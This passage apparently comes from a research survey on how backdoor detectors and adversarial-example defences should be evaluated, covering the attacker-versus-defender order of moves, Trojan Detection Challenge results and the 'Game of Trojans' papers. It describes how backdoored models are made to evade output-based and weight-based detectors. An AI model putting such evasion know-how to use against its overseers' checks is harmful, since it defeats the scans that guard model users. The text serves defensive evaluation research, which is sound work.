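Another detector added randomness to the network and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. It flagged 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why the attack was failing and revised it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after one attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much, because images that fooled the attacker's own copy also fooled the defender's version 90% of the time.

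A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked mainly by disrupting the search procedure that standard attacks use, though adversarial examples still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence's inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under attack, but a stronger attack that they had dismissed as "computationally impossible" reduced it to zero. The other two defences both trained the network on adversarial examples, and the better one still classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack.

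Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in 2020, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) concludes from their work that evaluations must use an attacker who knows how the defence works and is free to change strategy in response.

The cycle has continued. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best existing defences that adjust a model's outputs. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), standard attack software makes a newer group of defences, which give the network extra "dummy" classes, look stronger than they are. The software pushes an image into a dummy class and counts this as a success, although the misclassification does the defender no harm. Some defences do withstand adaptive attacks, but they have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*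 notes that training on adversarial examples lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and scales poorly to large models. The guarantees from randomized smoothing usually cover only changes too small for people to see.

Researchers who work on language models may have forgotten some of these lessons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions are now tested less rigorously than defences against adversarial examples were a decade ago. Similarly, *SoK* (2025), a survey of how backdoor defences are evaluated, found that researchers had tested only a small fraction of them against recent attacks.

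### Who has to commit first

An attacker trying to get an input past a monitor can prepare it after the operator installs the monitor. If the operator changes the monitor, the attacker can prepare a new input, as happened when Bailey and colleagues retrained theirs. An attacker who ships a backdoored model is in a worse position, because they can't alter a customer's copy. The customer can inspect it years later with a test that didn't exist when the attacker finished the model.

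A small game shows how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose a defender has time to run only one of two detectors, one that reads activations and one that reads weights, and the attacker can hide the backdoor from only one of them. The table gives the chance of detection.

| | Defender checks activations | Defender checks weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hides from the activation detector | 10% | 90% |
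| Attacker hides from the weight detector | 90% | 10% |

If the attacker moves last, they see which detector the defender uses and hide the backdoor from it, so the chance of detection is 10%. If the defender moves last, they know how the attacker hid the backdoor and use the other detector, so the chance of detection is 90%.

If both choose in secret, the chance is 50%. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender checks activations. The chance of detection is then

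$$0.1p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$$

if the attacker hides from the activation detector, and $0.1 + 0.8p$ if they hide from the weight detector. An attacker who knows the defender's habits will choose whichever is lower. With $p = 0.7$, for example, hiding from the activation detector brings the chance down to 34%. The defender does best with $p = 0.5$, which makes both expressions equal to 50%.

A defender who moves last rarely knows how the attacker hid the backdoor, but may have time to run both detectors. If their errors are independent, at least one will catch the backdoor 91% of the time. But running more detectors also produces more false alarms. Ten detectors that each flag 1% of clean models would together flag almost 10% of them.

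The defender has an advantage only if the attacker can't hide from both detectors at once. If the attacker could, every entry in the table would be 10% and the order of moves wouldn't matter. The order also doesn't matter for tests covered by a proof that the backdoor is undetectable.

Moving last can't undo harm that a backdoor has already done, and an attacker who needs the trigger to work only once may not care about later scans. To move last, the customer also has to keep the model and scan it again. If the attacker supplies regular updates, each one gives them a new move, although a cautious customer could delay installing an update until newer detectors have checked it.

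### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference let attackers and defenders take turns. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 70 teams made 1,210 submissions. The organisers gave AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50%.

In the *Evasive Trojans Track* of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), each team had to submit 200 backdoored networks that classify handwritten digits. The organisers specified the triggers and the wrong answers, and the triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average. Three detectors then examined the networks, and the team's score was the highest AUROC that any detector achieved. One was the output-based detector MNTD, which the organisers trained on some of the team's own networks, with labels, and tested on the others. Few real defenders have labelled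 examples of the attack they face. The attackers knew MNTD's design in advance and could practise with five trial submissions a day for about three months, or roughly 450 in all, according to the track's page.

| Backdoored networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |
| Organisers' own evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Third-placed team | 54.2% |
| Second-placed team (NJUST) | 52.6% |
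| Winner (Di Tang) | 49.3% |

These scores make the attacks look slightly better than they were. An AUROC of 30% means a detector ranks the networks mostly backwards, so a defender who reversed its scores would get 70%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 50%. Even allowing for this, they found that the leading entries were harder to detect than the organisers' own evasive trojans. The leading teams also reduced MNTD to chance performance, even though it could train on the attacker's networks. The organisers believe nobody had done this before under that condition.

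Meanwhile, other teams were building detectors using 1,000 labelled networks, half of them with backdoors. The networks came in equal numbers from four image datasets, so about 250 classified digits. The organisers had made these backdoors harder to find than usual. Three well-known detectors scored between 62.9% and 73.7% on the test set, while the best team scored 99.98%.

The final round tested these detectors on the attackers' work. The organisers used NJUST's method to make a new set of 1,000 digit-recognition networks, half of them with backdoors. The well-known detectors did badly again, scoring 60.3%, 49.8% and 49.0%. Two of the competitors scored 100% and a third scored 99.7%. Di Tang, who had also won the attackers' part, was one of the two who scored 100%.

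The competitors had no labelled examples of NJUST's backdoors. Under the rules on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, teams got no training data for the final round and were to use their earlier methods "without modification". They had three days and five submissions, according to the challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page. The perfect scores are therefore more impressive than if the detectors had trained on the same attack.

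Two other things did make the task easier. The test networks had the same kinds of triggers and target labels as the labelled networks, as the organisers told teams in the notice *Final Round Dataset* (2022). The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) also let teams analyse the unlabelled test networks as a group. Half of them had backdoors made by a single method, so a team could sort the networks into two clusters and then only had to decide which cluster was clean. A buyer with one suspicious model can't do this. Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the winning teams used this approach.

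The attackers had evaded the detectors they knew about, and the defenders then used different ones. MNTD reads only a network's outputs, while at least two of the three leading teams in the final round read its weights. One used simple statistics of each layer, and the other ran a classifier on the weights themselves. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading existing detectors is "not a strong assurance" of evading all possible ones. They also suggested that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

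The evidence for that second conclusion is weaker. The final round used only small, five-layer networks that read digits. The weight classifier that Huster and colleagues built later was less reliable on digit-reading networks from the same competition. Yan and colleagues evaded a classifier of the winning kind just by changing how intensively they trained the backdoor. The competition also ended after the defenders' turn, so the attackers never could study the winning detectors. With another round, the scores might well have fallen again.

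Detecting a backdoor was also much easier than finding its trigger. In a separate part of the competition, teams received networks that they knew contained backdoors, and they had to predict where in the image the trigger went. The organisers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true locations by the total area the two covered. The best team averaged 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for the better of two existing methods.

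### The two "Game of Trojans" papers

Two papers reached a much gloomier conclusion for defenders by treating the contest as a mathematical game. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022), in *Game of Trojans*, set a backdoored model against a detector that sends random inputs to a model and judges the outputs. The detector is a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. In each round, the detector first learns to distinguish the backdoored model's outputs from a clean model's, and the attacker then adjusts the backdoored model to make this harder. In simplified form, the two sides compete over

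$$\min_{f_T}\,\max_{h}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - h(f_T(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log h(f_C(x))\big] + L(f_T)$$

Here $f_T$ is the backdoored model, $f_C$ is the clean one, $x$ is a random input, and $h$ is the probability the detector assigns to an output having come from the clean model. The last term, $L(f_T)$, measures how often the backdoored model fails to do what the attacker wants, on inputs with and without the trigger. The detector tries to maximize the total, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

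To find the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, start with the detector. Suppose that the backdoored model produces the output $z$ with probability $q_T(z)$ and the clean model with probability $q_C(z)$. The best possible detector answers

$$h(z) = \frac{q_C(z)}{q_C(z) + q_T(z)}$$

For example, if an output is four times as likely to come from the clean model as from the backdoored one, the detector returns 0.8. The attacker's best response is to make the two models' output distributions identical. The detector then returns 0.5 for every output, which is no better than chance. Sahabandu and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins with probability one.

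In tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and satellite images, the backdoored models always evaded the detector. Evasion lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.4% on digits but changed it little on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 result is weak, however, because the detector also missed an ordinary backdoor that wasn't designed to evade it.

The second paper, also called *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), has the same structure and equilibrium, but it uses a better-known detector and gives the attacker more information.

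| | 2022 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Small network that judges outputs for random inputs | MNTD, also based on outputs |
| What the attacker knows | Statistics of the random inputs, such as their average | That such a detector is in use, and enough to train a copy |
| Order of moves | Detector, then attacker, repeatedly | The same, for 20 rounds, then tested with each side moving last |
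| Equilibrium | Identical outputs, so the detector can only guess | The same |

In the 2024 paper, the attacker makes both the attacker's and the detector's moves before releasing the model. This took 46 to 78 hours of training, depending on the dataset. The next table shows results for one of the two trigger types tested, a pattern that replaces part of the input. Losses are in percentage points, compared with an ordinary backdoor.

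| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary backdoor | AUROC, attacker last | AUROC, defender last | Accuracy lost | Attack success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Spoken commands | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% | 8.5 | 3.1 |

With the other kind of trigger, which blends into the whole input, the AUROC was 0% when the attacker moved last and 75% to 88% when the defender moved last. The order of moves made a large difference in these tests, though it makes none at the equilibrium.

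The tests had not reached the equilibrium, where the AUROC would be 50% whoever moved last. An AUROC of 0% means that the detector ranked every backdoored model as cleaner than every clean one. The attacker had overshot that point, and a defender could have caught every backdoor by reversing the scores. When the defender moved last, they could retrain the detector on labelled outputs from the attacker's latest models. A real defender would have to recreate the attack to get such examples.

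The theory favours the attacker so strongly because of several assumptions, the most important being that the detector sees only a model's outputs for random inputs. Random inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can behave like a clean one on all of them. The proofs also assume that hiding the backdoor never conflicts with accuracy or attack success. Sahabandu and colleagues justify this by the spare capacity of large networks, but the losses on spoken commands suggest that it can.

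In the 2024 paper, Sahabandu and colleagues write that no other defender could do better against the attacker's final model. Their proof supports this only for defenders who judge the same outputs, and their 2022 paper had noted that access to a network's inner layers could improve detection. Results from the Trojan Detection Challenge are consistent with both points. MNTD did about as well as chance on NJUST's networks, much as the theory predicts for a detector based on outputs, while detectors that read the same networks' weights were almost perfect.

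### What a fair test must state

A detection rate means little unless the researchers also report whether the attacker or the detector moved last. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and someone has to design a new one. For backdoors, it makes sense to report detection rates for both orders. The rate with the attacker moving last applies to a company that scans each download once with a published detector. An archive that rescans its models every year can hope for a rate closer to the one with the detector moving last, provided that its new detectors look for traces the attacker didn't think to hide.

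Evaluators must also state what each side knows. The attacker might know the detector's general design, its trained weights or its exact threshold. The defender might have the training data, clean models of the same design, or labelled examples of the attack. It also matters whether the defender judges one model at a time or a large group from the same attacker, as in the final round of the competition.

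Another requirement is to set realistic limits on the attacker, including which parts of the data and model they control and how often they can test their backdoor against the detector. The teams in the competition had about 450 attempts, while an attacker with a private copy of the detector can make as many as their resources allow. Athalye and colleagues warn against artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

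The budget should also include the effort that the testers put into the attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a defence can fail, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is therefore good evidence only if skilled people tried hard. A half-hearted attempt can mislead, as with the detector that flagged 60% of Carlini and Wagner's images on the first attempt.

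Finally, the test must report how much accuracy and attack success the evasive backdoor loses compared with an ordinary one. Otherwise a backdoor that hardly works could count as a successful evasion. The competition dealt with this by rejecting entries whose triggers worked less than 97% of the time. A fixed minimum is simple, but it leaves out cases where an attacker would accept a weaker backdoor in return for a much lower risk of detection. Showing how the detection rate changes as the attacker gives up more accuracy or attack success would be more informative. If attackers can evade a detector only by making their triggers fail half the time, the detector is still useful.

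Some of the older advice on reporting still applies. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate, and testing on more than handwritten digits, because several detectors that helped a little on digits were useless on CIFAR-10. *SoK* recommends choosing varied datasets and model families, and both established and recent attacks, rather than simply adding more of each. Researchers should also decide in advance whether high or low detector scores mean "backdoored", and treat an AUROC far below 50% as a sign that the backdoor has left a trace.

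Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to publish their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the inventors had not released their code. The drawback of publishing a backdoor detector is that every later attacker can move after the defender. But a detector that outsiders have never attacked may have weaknesses its owner doesn't know about. A defender could publish some detectors and keep others secret for later scans, after asking a few trusted researchers to try to break them.
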